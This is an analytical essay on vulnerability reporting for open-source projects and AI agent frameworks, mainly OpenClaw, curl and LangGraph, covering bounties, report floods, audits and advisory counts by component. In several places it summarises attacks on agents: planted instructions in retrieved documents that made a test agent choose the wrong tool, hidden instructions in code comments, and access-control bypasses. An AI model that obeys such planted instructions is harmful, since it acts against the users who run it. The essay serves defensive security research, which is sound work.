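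Google lowered its bug bounty payouts for Chrome and raised those for Android, with a top reward of $1.5 million for one especially difficult attack on its phones. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* also reports that the Android programme now favours flaws that AI tools find less easily. These changes keep money available for skilled researchers but don't stop others from sending weak reports.

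The loss of huntr mattered most for agent frameworks. Curl is not agent software, and the Internet Bug Bounty helped indirectly by covering Node.js, which Flowise runs on. Google's paused programme covered only Google's own open-source projects, and reports on projects closely linked to its AI products go to a separate bounty that remains open. Neither would have paid for a flaw in OpenClaw, LangChain or Langflow.

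OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction for its own products. Its safety bounty pays for some reports of prompt injection that OpenClaw's maintainers would close. It also requires that an attack work at least half the time, which makes reports easier to check. If attempts are independent, four tries of an attack that works half the time have about a 94 percent chance of producing at least one success. But the bounty would pay nothing for showing that a line in the dentist's letter could hijack OpenClaw.

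### What happened when curl stopped paying

In its notice, the curl project blamed the bounty payments for the poor reports, and for a few weeks the evidence seemed to support this. In late February, Stenberg wrote that such reports had largely stopped since the bounty ended. But he wondered whether the move to GitHub had contributed, and whether the people who sent poor reports just hadn't found out where to submit them yet.

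After curl returned to HackerOne without a bounty, it received more reports than before. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put them at about twice the 2025 rate by April. In a May post that Willison (2026) quoted, he counted more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The bounty had existed since 2019, years before the flood of reports began, and reports surged again after it ended.

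The reports also improved. About 15 or 16 percent now described real vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as in 2024, and more of the rest pointed to ordinary bugs. When asked what the project had changed, Stenberg said that it had changed nothing and that the tools had changed. He didn't mention that curl had just stopped paying for reports, which may well have discouraged people who invented flaws for money. Still, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they were seeing the same trend, which the end of curl's bounty cannot explain.

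The quality of reports improved, but the work of checking them did not shrink. Of every 100 reports in 2025, at least 95 did not describe a vulnerability. Once reports arrived twice as fast, the same period brought 200, of which about 31 described vulnerabilities and 169 did not. Google complained that most automated submissions were invalid, while Stenberg calls the reports high quality, but both may be describing much the same mixture.

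There is some evidence that higher bounties attract a larger share of reports that aren't useful. In an initial inspection, Ayala and Garcia found that huntr paid more for AI flaws than for others, and that reviewers dismissed a larger share of the AI reports as merely informative or not applicable. But the AI reports came later, when far more people had access to language models, so the higher bounties may not be the cause.

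After ending the bounty, curl's maintainers limited the time they spent on vulnerability reports by accepting none in July. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Customers with paid support contracts were exempt, so any company worried about the pause could have bought one, but none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. Companies relying on curl also passed up an obvious chance to pay for some of the checking.

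Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, which Stenberg hopes will spread the work among more people. More than 90 percent of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws.

Valid reports also create work, some of it outside the project. Stenberg complains that AI tools now find real faults triggered by combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Security teams around the world still update their copies of curl for each resulting CVE, even if the flaw would never have harmed anyone.

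A project may also have to keep justifying its decision after it rejects a report. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug that it considered too unlikely to matter, but the finder wanted a CVE identifier for it. The finder took the case to MITRE, which asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June before agreeing with the project.

### OpenClaw's 1,309 reports

OpenClaw pays nothing for reports, yet it received 1,309 between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day. A bounty might have drawn even more. OpenClaw's maintainers published 535 of the reports as advisories and closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 in neither group. In OpenClaw's account of these figures, Steinberger recalls that an advisory used to be a rare event for which a maintainer dropped everything. Maintainers could not respond that way to so many reports a day.

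About 41 percent of the OpenClaw reports led to an advisory, a much higher share than at curl. The most likely reason is that OpenClaw's code was new and changing quickly, while people had been searching curl's code for vulnerabilities for decades.

Reports marked critical fared worse. Of 109, the maintainers published 14 and closed 95, or 87 percent. Steinberger takes this to mean that the most alarming reports are the most likely to be nonsense. Finders have a reason to exaggerate, since a critical report tends to get attention first. But maintainers can lower a report's severity when they accept it. Any report they downgraded before publication would no longer count as critical, which would raise the rejection rate among those still marked critical.

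Nobody has measured how long OpenClaw's maintainers spent on the invalid reports. The usual estimate of two to eight hours per report comes from Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. He told Axios that the work becomes burdensome "if it takes" a maintainer that long, so the figure is an illustration. At that rate, the 746 invalid reports would have taken roughly 1,500 to 6,000 hours.

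In 2025, Stenberg gave figures that allow a second estimate. He wrote that each report to curl took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, which comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. The last column of the table assumes 40-hour weeks over the 111 days.

| Basis | Hours per report | Hours for 746 reports | Full-time workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson, low | 2 | 1,492 | 2.4 |
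| Robinson, high | 8 | 5,968 | 9.4 |
| Stenberg, low | 1.5 | 1,119 | 1.8 |
| Stenberg, high | 12 | 8,952 | 14.1 |

OpenClaw's true figure is probably near the bottom of these ranges or below them. Many of the bad reports Steinberger describes, such as complaints that an agent runs commands, take only minutes to recognise. If a maintainer could close each report in 15 minutes, all 746 would have taken less than 190 hours. But these totals leave out the time spent checking the 535 published reports and fixing the flaws they described.

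Most of OpenClaw's maintainers have day jobs, but companies with an interest in the project have provided some help. Tencent added full-time maintainers whose work includes security, and NVIDIA contributed engineers' time. Smaller projects rarely get such help. Robinson estimated that a less popular project used to receive about one report a month, so it would have had little reason to organise a security team. Axios points out that OpenClaw has itself added to other projects' workload, because it lets almost anyone set up an agent that searches open-source code and submits reports on its own.

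It is also unclear how many of the 746 reports were worthless. The maintainers judged validity by their own policy, and someone judging by harm to users would have accepted some of the reports the maintainers closed. The policy's wording also changed during those months, so similar reports might have received different verdicts. Outsiders cannot easily check because GitHub gives projects no way to publish rejected reports, which was one of Stenberg's complaints about it. Curl publishes its rejected reports along with the valid ones.

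### Bugs that AI discovered

The figures from curl and OpenClaw come from maintainers with strong feelings about bad reports. *Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Two language models labelled the reports separately, and human reviewers settled the disagreements. Most of the reports concern ordinary bugs, so they are only a rough guide to private security reports.

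Liu and colleagues separate bugs that AI discovered from bugs that people ran into and then diagnosed or wrote up with AI. AI discovered only 396 of the bugs, but 372 of those reports arrived in the first nine months of 2026. About half came from reading source code. Most reports with no known AI involvement came from people who hit a problem while using the software.

Maintainers confirmed AI-discovered bugs at a rate 10.92 percentage points lower than other reports from the same project and quarter, but did not reject them significantly more often. They gave no clear verdict on 62.37 percent of the AI-discovered bugs and replied to fewer than one in five within 30 days. Of the 160 that closed within 90 days, 71 closed with no verdict and no comments.

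In these cases, nobody spent time checking the reports. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers see little reason to investigate a possible fault that no user has run into. That is often sensible for an ordinary bug. A security report is harder to ignore because an attacker may look for the kind of fault that users never run into, and because the finder may publish the report after the agreed delay.

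The total number of reports to these projects stayed fairly stable, even as the share involving AI rose from 0.7 percent in 2024 to 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. The sharp contrast with curl may mean that the flood mainly affects security reporting, where a finder can earn money, credit or a CVE. But Liu and colleagues excluded every project with more than 4,000 issues over the period, except the Linux kernel, which would have removed the most heavily flooded projects.

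Reports with any AI involvement also seem to be getting better. Among those that received a verdict, the valid share rose by about five percentage points a quarter. But the share without a verdict grew from 43 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026, so some of the improvement could come from maintainers deciding only the clearer cases. Maintainers increasingly use AI to check reports. It was involved in 3.4 percent of their replies in the first nine months of 2026, up from 0.07 percent in 2024, most often to investigate code.

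A finder can do much of the checking before sending a report. Liu et al. tried this with 53 AI-discovered bugs, rerunning each test on the latest version and asking colleagues to look for mistakes in how the test used the software. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not yet decided on the other 14. All 53 came from fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs until something fails, so each report began with a failure that the maintainer could repeat. Someone who suspects a gap in an agent's approval rules has no such failure to start from and must build a demonstration.

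AI can help build a demonstration, but the result needs testing. Maintainers rejected 24 percent of the explicitly AI-generated demonstrations in the dataset (eight of 34), compared with 5 percent of the others. In May, somebody used Anthropic's Mythos model to examine curl and sent the project five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the maintainers agreed with one of them. In September, by contrast, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years and included a complete environment for reproducing it, and the maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours.

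## What security companies, academics and independent researchers gain

OpenClaw received about 12 reports a day without paying for any of them, so the people who sent them must have wanted something other than a bounty. A security company wants customers, an academic wants publications, and an independent researcher may want a reputation or a job. Finding a serious flaw in a famous project helps with all of these. In OpenClaw's account of its first months, Steinberger calls every CVE against the project "a career trophy".

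Hardly anyone gains from re-examining an obscure component, or from reporting that a search found nothing. If researchers choose targets that will bring them attention, they will search some software many times and leave other software unexamined, however much depends on it.

### AISLE's audit of OpenClaw

AISLE sells the AI system it uses to find and fix flaws. In early February 2026, it ran the system on OpenClaw for about two weeks. Around 16 February, AISLE announced that the system had found 15 (21 percent) of the 73 flaws for which OpenClaw had published advisories by then. In the announcement's title, AISLE called itself the "#1 Source" of OpenClaw security disclosures.

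Most of the 15 flaws were failures of access control, the checks that decide who may reach the agent and which commands it may run. The worst, with a CVSS score of 9.4, was in an extension for phoning the agent. It let anonymous callers bypass the list of permitted callers and use the agent's tools. Other flaws affected the adapters for particular chat services, the gateway's checks on connecting devices, and the approval of commands. In many cases, the check failed before the model received anything.

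OpenClaw's maintainers accepted all 15 of AISLE's findings, and users could already install fixes when AISLE announced the findings. AISLE says its system also helped write the fixes. Whatever AISLE's motives, the fixes made OpenClaw safer for anyone who had connected it to a phone line.

AISLE also had much to gain, as its website invites readers to see what its system can find in their own code. The company usually works on much older software, such as curl and the encryption library OpenSSL, which experts have spent decades searching for flaws. OpenClaw was a few months old and, by AISLE's account, few people had audited it. Flaws were therefore still easy to find, which is unusual in software with such a huge audience.

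The titles of AISLE's later posts suggest a similar choice of targets. One announces 16 CVEs in Wireshark, which AISLE calls the world's most popular network protocol analyser, and another six CVEs rated high or critical in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. A post about spending two weeks on a little-known library and finding nothing would attract few readers, and it could put off customers, who might conclude that the system had missed something.

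In October, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, signed a letter of intent to buy AISLE for an undisclosed price (Deschamps, *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle*, 2026). It had completed the purchase by mid-November (Nichols, *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*, 2026). Cohere said that it wanted to improve security for businesses and governments. AISLE had published many audits besides the one of OpenClaw, so the effect of that audit on the sale is impossible to judge. But a list of accepted findings in well-known software is useful evidence to show a buyer.

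### The claim about severity

AISLE's own table of credits gives little support for its claim that its findings "skew toward the top of the severity scale". The last column below, which is not in AISLE's table, shows the share of findings that were high or critical.

| Credited source | Total | Critical | High | Moderate | Low | High or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | 15 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 67% |
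| vincentkoc | 9 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 44% |
| p80n-sec | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| yueyueL | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| akhmittra | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20% |
| aether-ai-agent | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 31 | 2 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 74% |

Ten of AISLE's 15 findings (67 percent) were high or critical, compared with 39 of 60 (65 percent) from all the other sources together. For 15 findings, that difference amounts to a quarter of one finding.

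The row for everyone else gives a total of 31, but its four severity figures add up to 32. AISLE notes that all the totals sum to 75, more than the 73 advisories because some credit several finders. That sum is correct with the 31, so one of the row's severity figures is probably too high. Depending on which one, the share for the other sources is between 63 and 65 percent, which doesn't change the conclusion.

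AISLE compares well with the five other sources named in the table, whose combined share was 55 percent, but less well with the people in the last row, who had only a few findings each and a share of more than 70 percent. AISLE found one of the three critical flaws and none of the low-severity ones, but with only 15 findings, that could easily be chance. AISLE correctly said that it had the most findings rated high or above, but this was mainly because it had the most findings overall.

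The claim to be the largest source is sound, but AISLE's row combines the credits of three people, while each of the other named rows is a single account. The ranking also describes one moment in a very busy period. OpenClaw had published 535 advisories by the end of April, and those 15 were less than 3 percent of them. AISLE had other reports in progress, so its eventual share may have been higher.

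### What academics can publish

An academic needs a result that reviewers will accept as new and important. For a paper about finding flaws, that usually means many confirmed flaws in software the reviewers have heard of, and a better score than earlier tools. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide both in *AGENTLENS*. They ran an automated audit on five open-source coding agents, each with more than 24,000 GitHub stars, and confirmed 44 flaws by triggering each one in a running agent. The audit took about 40 minutes per agent.

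Twelve of the 44 flaws have CVEs, which the paper lists in its introduction. Four are in Aider, three in MetaGPT and five in Roo-Code. The other two agents, Goose and Cline, had 20 of the flaws between them but no CVEs yet. Academics want CVEs as much as companies do, because CVEs are evidence to reviewers that someone outside the research team took the findings seriously. An equally dangerous flaw in an agent with 200 stars might take as much work to find but would impress fewer people.

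Lv and colleagues also report in their summary that their tool found 3.67 times as many flaws as AgentFuzz, an earlier academic tool. This ratio comes from Langflow alone, where their tool found 11 flaws and AgentFuzz found three. In Aider, the other program they used for comparison, their tool found eight and AgentFuzz found none. A third tool, Agent Audit, found nothing in Langflow, and Lv and colleagues treat this as evidence of its limits. Academics have little reason to publish an audit of their own that found nothing if readers will take the result as a weakness of the tool.

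The total also depends on what counts as a flaw. In several of the 12 CVEs, an agent obeys instructions hidden in a project's documentation or code comments. OpenClaw's maintainers would probably close some such reports as prompt injection only. Lv and colleagues count an attack if it causes a concrete security violation despite the agent's existing protections. This broader standard is defensible, and it produces a longer list.

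Publication rewards some slow work that would bring a company few customers. Ma and colleagues, for example, labelled recorded flaws by hand and showed that very few of them depend on a language model. That finding would be dull for a security company, but it is the main result for an academic paper about how common such flaws are.

Academics also use flaws that others have made public to test their own tools. Lv and colleagues further tested their tool on 20 OpenClaw flaws that already had CVEs. It found 15, while the language model inside it, working alone in three attempts, found none, two and two. Such a test measures how well a tool finds flaws like those people have already found, but it is weaker evidence of how well the tool would work on parts of a system that nobody has examined.

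### Learning the trade

Christopher Lusk had worked on managing known vulnerabilities in Linux and containers, and he started looking for new ones to learn how to find them. He audited nine agent frameworks in a month, choosing them partly because security researchers had not yet given them much attention. Lusk dates the work to April 2025 in *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks*, but this is probably a mistake for 2026, since OpenClaw did not exist until November 2025.

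Lusk looked mainly for places where a framework handled a web address or file path without a check it applied to the same data elsewhere. He sent developers 18 reports. By his count, they had accepted and fixed six, closed two and still had seven open, which leaves three unexplained. OpenClaw fixed three of his findings within hours. The developers of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, closed one as intended behaviour. Lusk disagreed at first but later accepted their reasoning.

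Lusk found nothing to report in two of the nine frameworks, CrewAI and IronClaw, and published that too, writing that leaving it out would have been misleading. Finders rarely publish such results. Doing so was perhaps easier for Lusk than for AISLE because he had no product to sell. He did have a reputation to build, and reporting that a search found nothing can make a beginner look careful.

The two clean results are weak evidence that the software is safe. Lusk covered nine frameworks alone in a month, which left only three or four days for each, and he also scanned 1,139 Model Context Protocol servers. He credits IronClaw's result to Rust, the programming language its developers used to rebuild OpenClaw's design. Rust may well have helped, but IronClaw is a single case, and it differs from OpenClaw in more than its language.

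Some of Lusk's most useful work could not have earned him a CVE. He built a test agent with LlamaIndex and added a document containing planted instructions to the texts it searched. The agent chose the wrong tool in 50 to 83 percent of trials when it received the raw text, but the planted instructions had no measurable effect when another component summarised the text first. Lusk did not report this as a vulnerability because LlamaIndex's policy excludes prompt injection, but the result is useful to developers choosing between the two designs.

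He also found two of his OpenClaw flaws by studying the project's security fixes and looking for similar mistakes nearby. This is efficient because a fix shows what kind of mistake the programmers tend to make. It also means that researchers search more in places where people have already found flaws.

### From finder to maintainer

Vincent Koc told GitHub that he took up security work to get Steinberger's attention. By mid-February, the account vincentkoc had nine credits in AISLE's table, more than any other account. In July, OpenClaw announced the first full-time team of its new foundation, with Koc as chief architect. Security reports got him into the project, though he presumably did much else to earn the position.

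Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australian penetration tester, was among the first to point out OpenClaw's weaknesses, and made a fake malicious skill called "What would Elon do?", according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenClaw then brought him in as lead security adviser. According to its trust page, he was in charge of the threat model, the planned code review and the process for handling reports.

O'Reilly founded one security company, Dvuln, and co-founded another, Aether AI, which builds automated attack systems. His website describes his OpenClaw role alongside this business, where prospective clients will see it. AISLE's table also credits four findings to an account called aether-ai-agent. If the account belongs to Aether AI, as its name suggests, a company connected to OpenClaw's security adviser was collecting credits for flaws in OpenClaw. There is nothing improper in that, but it shows that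 finders can be hard to classify as outsiders or insiders.

A job inside the project also makes a finder's work less visible. Koc, for example, will get no advisory credit for flaws he catches before release.

### Paying for repair

Most help with repair comes from companies that use OpenClaw or build on it. In April, the workplace software company Atlassian assigned security engineer Jesse Merhi to the project full time. Merhi (2026), in *How I Accidentally Ended Up Helping Secure OpenClaw*, recalls his manager telling him to stop all his other work. The core team had only 15 to 20 people, so one full-time engineer made a noticeable difference. Merhi contributed more than 25 changes in a little over a month. His work includes a network proxy, which lets owners observe and control an agent's connections.

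Other companies contributed staff, tools or money:

- Besides providing full-time maintainers, Tencent connected OpenClaw's maintainers directly with its internal security team, so that the two could share information about vulnerabilities.
- NVIDIA worked with the project on checking ClawHub skills. Each skill now comes with a card describing what it does and where it came from, and a scanner looks for hidden instructions, according to the OpenClaw blog.
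- OpenAI pays for the project's use of its models and supplies Codex Security, a tool that finds and fixes flaws. It has also become a major donor to the foundation, as OpenClaw announced in July.

The GitHub Secure Open Source Fund pays projects to improve their security and ties the money to results. In its fourth round, it spent more than $500,000 on 50 projects, including OpenClaw and LangChain. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, each project receives $6,000 during a three-week course, then $2,000 at a security check after six months and another $2,000 after a year. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote an incident response plan and audited the automated processes that build and test their code.

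Ten thousand dollars over a year is too little to employ an engineer, so the training may be worth more to a project than the cash. Josh Lehman, an OpenClaw maintainer, told GitHub that agents could do nearly anything he asked, but the course had taught him what to ask for. The fund also offered $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's cloud services, which help only projects that need them.

Companies that pay for repairs have their own reasons to favor some problems over others. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw with NVIDIA's models and a protective environment to run it in. Microsoft has built a workplace agent, Scout, on OpenClaw's technology. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to make agents ready for companies to use (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). All three have good reason to fix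 flaws that would affect their customers, but much less reason to repair a chat adapter that no business uses.

In OpenClaw's account of the work, Steinberger writes that most of the added protection addresses threats from several people sharing a system, which most users never face. Some of it took features away from ordinary users, but the maintainers went ahead because companies now relied on the software. For someone who uses OpenClaw on their own laptop, some of these changes will have brought inconvenience and little benefit. They do benefit from the checks on ClawHub skills, since they might install one.

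The attention OpenClaw gets attracts this help as well as security researchers. By July, its foundation was working with more than 30 organisations. A small framework with the same flaws might attract neither researchers nor sponsors.

### Steinberger's complaint

Steinberger writes in OpenClaw's account that "the security industry rewards disclosure, not repair." He would give more credit to someone who found and fixed a flaw than to someone who filed an alarming report. He has an interest in this view, since disclosures make his project look worse and repairs improve it. Still, the way finders present their work largely supports his claim. AISLE helped fix the flaws it found, yet its headline counted disclosures. Lv and colleagues give the number of flaws and CVEs in their summary but say much less there about fixes. A CVE gives a finder a permanent, numbered public record, which is easier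 to notice than a good patch among thousands of other changes.

OpenClaw asks people who report flaws to propose a fix, give steps for reproducing the flaw and show evidence of harm. Reports that lack any of these go to the back of the queue. The maintainers say this filters out results that people have copied from automated scanners without understanding them. In return, OpenClaw promises credit in the advisory and says it will consider bounties for serious flaws case by case.

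There are good reasons to reward discovery on its own, though. Maintainers can't fix a flaw they don't know about, and an attacker may find it first. Finding a flaw and fixing it also take different skills. An outsider may see that a check is missing without knowing what else in the framework depends on its absence. The automated repair in LlamaIndex addressed the symptom and blocked harmless queries. Requiring a fix could also discourage reports of problems that have no easy fix, such as a dangerous default setting, and users may most need to know about those.

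OpenClaw also spent little on discovery because it paid no bounties. Finders mostly received public credit, so giving them less of it would weaken one of their few reasons to report privately and wait for a fix.

Rewarding fixes also causes problems. OpenClaw once gave contributors badges showing how many of their changes the maintainers had accepted, and the maintainers treated a high number as a sign of trust. Koc told GitHub that people began copying other contributors' proposed changes to raise their own totals. Some contributors used automated systems to submit hundreds of changes, and one company used a proposed change to advertise its product. Merhi counted about 4,000 proposed changes waiting in May. If fixes earned as much credit as CVEs, the maintainers could expect many more proposed changes.

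AI is making fixes easier to write, much as it did with reports. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched the code changes cited in reviewed GitHub advisories and found 448 advisories with a change that openly credited a coding agent. Until November 2025, at most 1.1 percent of each month's advisories cited such a change, but from July to September 2026 the monthly share was 6.4 to 9.9 percent. These percentages include a few advisories whose changes only set up an agent. The true share may well be higher, because many programmers don't record that they used an agent, though the cited change is not always the fix.

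If reports and patches are both easy to produce, the work in short supply is checking whether a report is true and whether a patch is safe. Maintainers earn no CVE for that work, and often no pay. Steinberger is right that the people who do it deserve more credit, but that is a reason to pay for checking and repair too, as Atlassian and the GitHub fund do, rather than to reward discovery less.

Even then, someone who examined an obscure component and found no flaws would earn little from either kind of reward, because they would have nothing to disclose or repair. A commissioned audit avoids this problem if the client pays for the auditors' time rather than for each flaw. OpenClaw planned a manual review of its whole codebase, including the phone apps and the system that builds its releases. In a review like that, finding no flaws in a component is still worth reporting.

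## Which components and projects get examined

Researchers seldom publish the results when they look for vulnerabilities and find none. Anyone who wants to know which parts of an agent framework are safe therefore has to rely mostly on advisories, which list the vulnerabilities people found but not all the components they examined.

A full description of coverage would include which code the researcher read or tested, in which version, for what kinds of flaw and for how long. Someone who has searched a gateway for missing password checks has covered it for that flaw, but may have missed all others.

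The number of advisories for a component depends on both how many flaws it has and what share of them researchers have found, but only the number of advisories is public. Suppose a framework's gateway has 100 flaws and researchers have searched a tenth of it, while its sandbox has ten flaws and researchers have searched all of it. Each will have about ten advisories, even though the gateway still has about 90 unknown flaws and the sandbox has none.

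### What a low count can mean

A component with few advisories may simply be sound. But there are at least three other explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

| Why a component has few advisories | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|
| It is sound | Several capable finders searched it, described how, and found little |
| Nobody has examined it | No audit covers it, and the first serious search finds many flaws |
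| The developer's policy excludes reports about it | The maintainers have closed many reports about it as out of scope |
| Its failures are hard to describe as flaws | Researchers can demonstrate harm, but nobody can point to the code that needs fixing |

Most of this evidence is private or doesn't exist. Duplicate reports would be especially useful.

If two finders search the same component independently, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many flaws it has. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap. If each finder reports ten flaws and eight appear in both sets, the estimate is 10 × 10 ÷ 8, or about 12. The finders already have 12 between them, so there are probably few left to find. If only one flaw appears in both sets, the estimate is 100, and they have found 19.

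The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but finders tend to notice the same easy ones, so the estimate is usually too low. Maintainers could still make a rough estimate because they see the duplicates among their private reports. The public usually sees one advisory, however many people found the flaw.

### OpenClaw's ten components

Suwansathit and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown for any agent framework, sorting 470 OpenClaw advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by component. They also give figures for an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories, which must date from the second half of February.

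| Component | February | Share | April | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 21.1% | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels | 35 | 18.4% | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 24.2% | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 21.1% | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 17 | 8.9% | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 3.7% | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context | 5 | 2.6% | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system | 0 | 0.0% | 3 | 0.6% |
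| Model-provider interface | 0 | 0.0% | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 0.0% | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 190 | | 470 | |

By April, the gateway and the channels together had just over half the advisories. The gateway also had the most advisories rated high or critical, with 54. Both components deal directly with the outside world, so they are natural places for a finder to start.

The channels' total also reflects how OpenClaw's developers organised the code. They wrote 15 separate adapters for different chat services, each with its own check of who had sent a message. Of the 35 channel advisories in February, 13 recorded the same mistake of recognising permitted people by names that users could change. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared check would have prevented all 13. But if the developers had made the same mistake in a shared check, users would have faced much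 the same danger, and the maintainers might have published only one advisory.

OpenClaw's developers had tested the faulty check in the Telegram adapter. One test confirmed that the adapter let people in by username, and they took the passing test as a sign that the feature worked. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, they kept the test and reversed its expected result. Developers can therefore test thoroughly whether code works without anyone examining whether it is safe.

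OpenClaw's rate of publishing advisories also changed faster than the quality of its code could have. It published about four a day up to 16 February, more than 12 a day for the rest of that month, and about five a day from March to mid-April. Most likely, more people were looking for vulnerabilities in late February, or the maintainers were working through a backlog. In OpenClaw's account of its first months, Steinberger writes that incoming reports later fell as the team strengthened the software. He may be right, but reports would also have fallen if finders had lost interest or moved on to another project.

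Nobody seems to have planned which components to search. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the first 73 advisories as a coordinated audit, but AISLE's table lists six named sources and a large group of other people as the finders. If these finders worked independently, many of them may have examined the same components while nobody examined others.

### Novelty or policy

The four components at the bottom of the table have 17 advisories between them, or 3.6 percent of the total. Suwansathit and colleagues write that the low counts for the last three reflect how new these attack surfaces are, not an absence of risk. They point out that none of the three had any advisories in February and all had some by April. They are right not to treat a low count as a sign of safety, but novelty is a good explanation for only one of the three.

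The host system, meaning the laptop with its shell and files, is not a new target, and its count is low mainly because of how the researchers sorted the advisories. They assigned each flaw to the component where the faulty operation took place, and describe the host as the final target of attacks that begin elsewhere. If a stranger's command gets past the command policy and runs on the laptop, the flaw counts towards the command policy.

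Some of the dangers listed for the model-provider interface are weaknesses in the model itself, such as unusual sequences of text that confuse it. Someone who found one would probably report it to the company that made the model, if to anyone. OpenClaw would then have few advisories about this interface even if researchers studied the problem heavily.

Novelty is a more plausible explanation for communication between agents, since most people who run OpenClaw at home probably need only one agent. But the count is so small that how advisories are sorted matters here too. OpenClaw's maintainers accepted a report that a message from one agent session to another could look like an instruction from the user. Suwansathit and colleagues discuss this flaw in a section that mostly uses February figures, yet their table shows no February advisories on communication between agents. They probably counted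 it under the model's context, where it and the four injection flaws they describe would make up the five advisories in the table.

OpenClaw's scope policy could have had its greatest effect on the number of advisories about the model's context, because the maintainers reject reports of prompt injection that doesn't bypass a protection. They had closed 746 reports of all kinds as invalid by the end of April, but OpenClaw doesn't break that number down by component. If 58 of those (about 8 percent) concerned the model's context, finders would have sent at least as many reports about it as there were advisories about tool dispatch. Tool dispatch must have had rejected reports too, so this calculation only shows how easily the policy could have changed the ranking.

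The policy did not remove every such report. The code-hosting company GitLab keeps a public advisory database, whose OpenClaw entries include the flaw in messages between sessions. Another entry describes how strangers could put text into OpenClaw's logs, which a model might later read while helping someone troubleshoot. In both cases, the maintainers could identify code to change.

The policy's effect is hard to test by comparing dates, because the list of exclusions dates from 30 January, the day before the first advisory in the study, leaving no earlier period for comparison. The maintainers narrowed the wording on prompt injection around late February. If the old wording had been keeping valid reports out, the share of advisories about the model's context should have risen afterwards. Instead, it went from five of the first 190 advisories (2.6 percent) to six of the next 280 (2.1 percent).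 These numbers are too small to support a conclusion, and the maintainers may have been applying the narrower rule all along.

The policy probably explains much of the low count for the model's context but little of the other three low counts. OpenClaw's maintainers could check this by sorting the 746 closed reports by component and publishing only the totals, which would reveal no details to attackers.

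### The storage of an agent's memory

Memory, an important part of OpenClaw, has no row in the table. Suwansathit and colleagues include it among the seven parts of OpenClaw's architecture, but not among the ten components they use to sort flaws. Flaws in how the software stores conversations therefore count towards other components. GitLab lists one such flaw, which let OpenClaw read or write conversation records outside the folder meant for them. The table doesn't show whether anyone has examined this storage thoroughly.

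In agents built with LangGraph, a component called a checkpointer saves the agent's state after each step, so that the agent can continue a long task or return to an earlier point. On 11 June 2026, *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) described three flaws in the checkpointer. Porat works for the security company Check Point, which helped LangGraph's developers design and test the fixes.

Two of the flaws affected searches of the saved states, one when the states were stored in SQLite and the other when they were stored in Redis. In both, LangGraph did not properly separate a user's search terms from the database query. The third flaw could cause LangGraph to run code hidden in saved data when it loaded that data. An attacker who combined this flaw with the SQLite one could take control of the server. According to Check Point, this would expose the agent's passwords for other services, its full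 conversation history and any customer data it had handled.

The Hacker News (2026) lists severity scores of 6.8 for the loading flaw and 6.5 for the Redis flaw, both medium, but Check Point calls the combination critical. CVSS scores one flaw at a time, so adding up a component's scores won't show which flaws become much worse together.

The attack worked only against LangGraph applications that ran on the developer's own server, used one of those two databases and let users control the search. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, also offers a hosted service, which uses a different database and was not affected.

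LangGraph had about 46.5 million downloads a month when Check Point published its findings. Many downloads are automatic installations, so the number of users is far smaller, but the framework is still well known. Evidently, even a well-known project can have parts that security researchers haven't examined. Check Point says its researchers wanted to understand how agent frameworks handle saved state and did not expect to find a way to take over the server. They picked the checkpointer because every step of an agent's work depends on it, which is a better reason to examine a component than its number of past advisories.

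The same kind of storage was also a problem elsewhere. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Check Point's researchers presented 11 flaws in six frameworks in August. The article seems to have been written by an AI, so its details need some caution. It places the worst flaw in the checkpoint feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework, and reports that Microsoft paid $10,000 for it but nobody issued a CVE. If so, that storage was examined, found unsafe and repaired, but a count of CVEs would not reflect this. The six frameworks also included CrewAI, in which Christopher Lusk had found nothing to report during his month of audits.

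### Comparing projects

The best comparison between projects comes from Safety, a company that sells a vulnerability database. In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, Costa analysed 1,352 advisories for Python packages from the first half of 2026. AI tools accounted for 16 percent of January's advisories and 34 percent of June's. Open WebUI, a self-hosted web interface for chatting with language models, had the most advisories of any package, with 78. PraisonAI came next with 76. Django, a long-established web framework, had 16.

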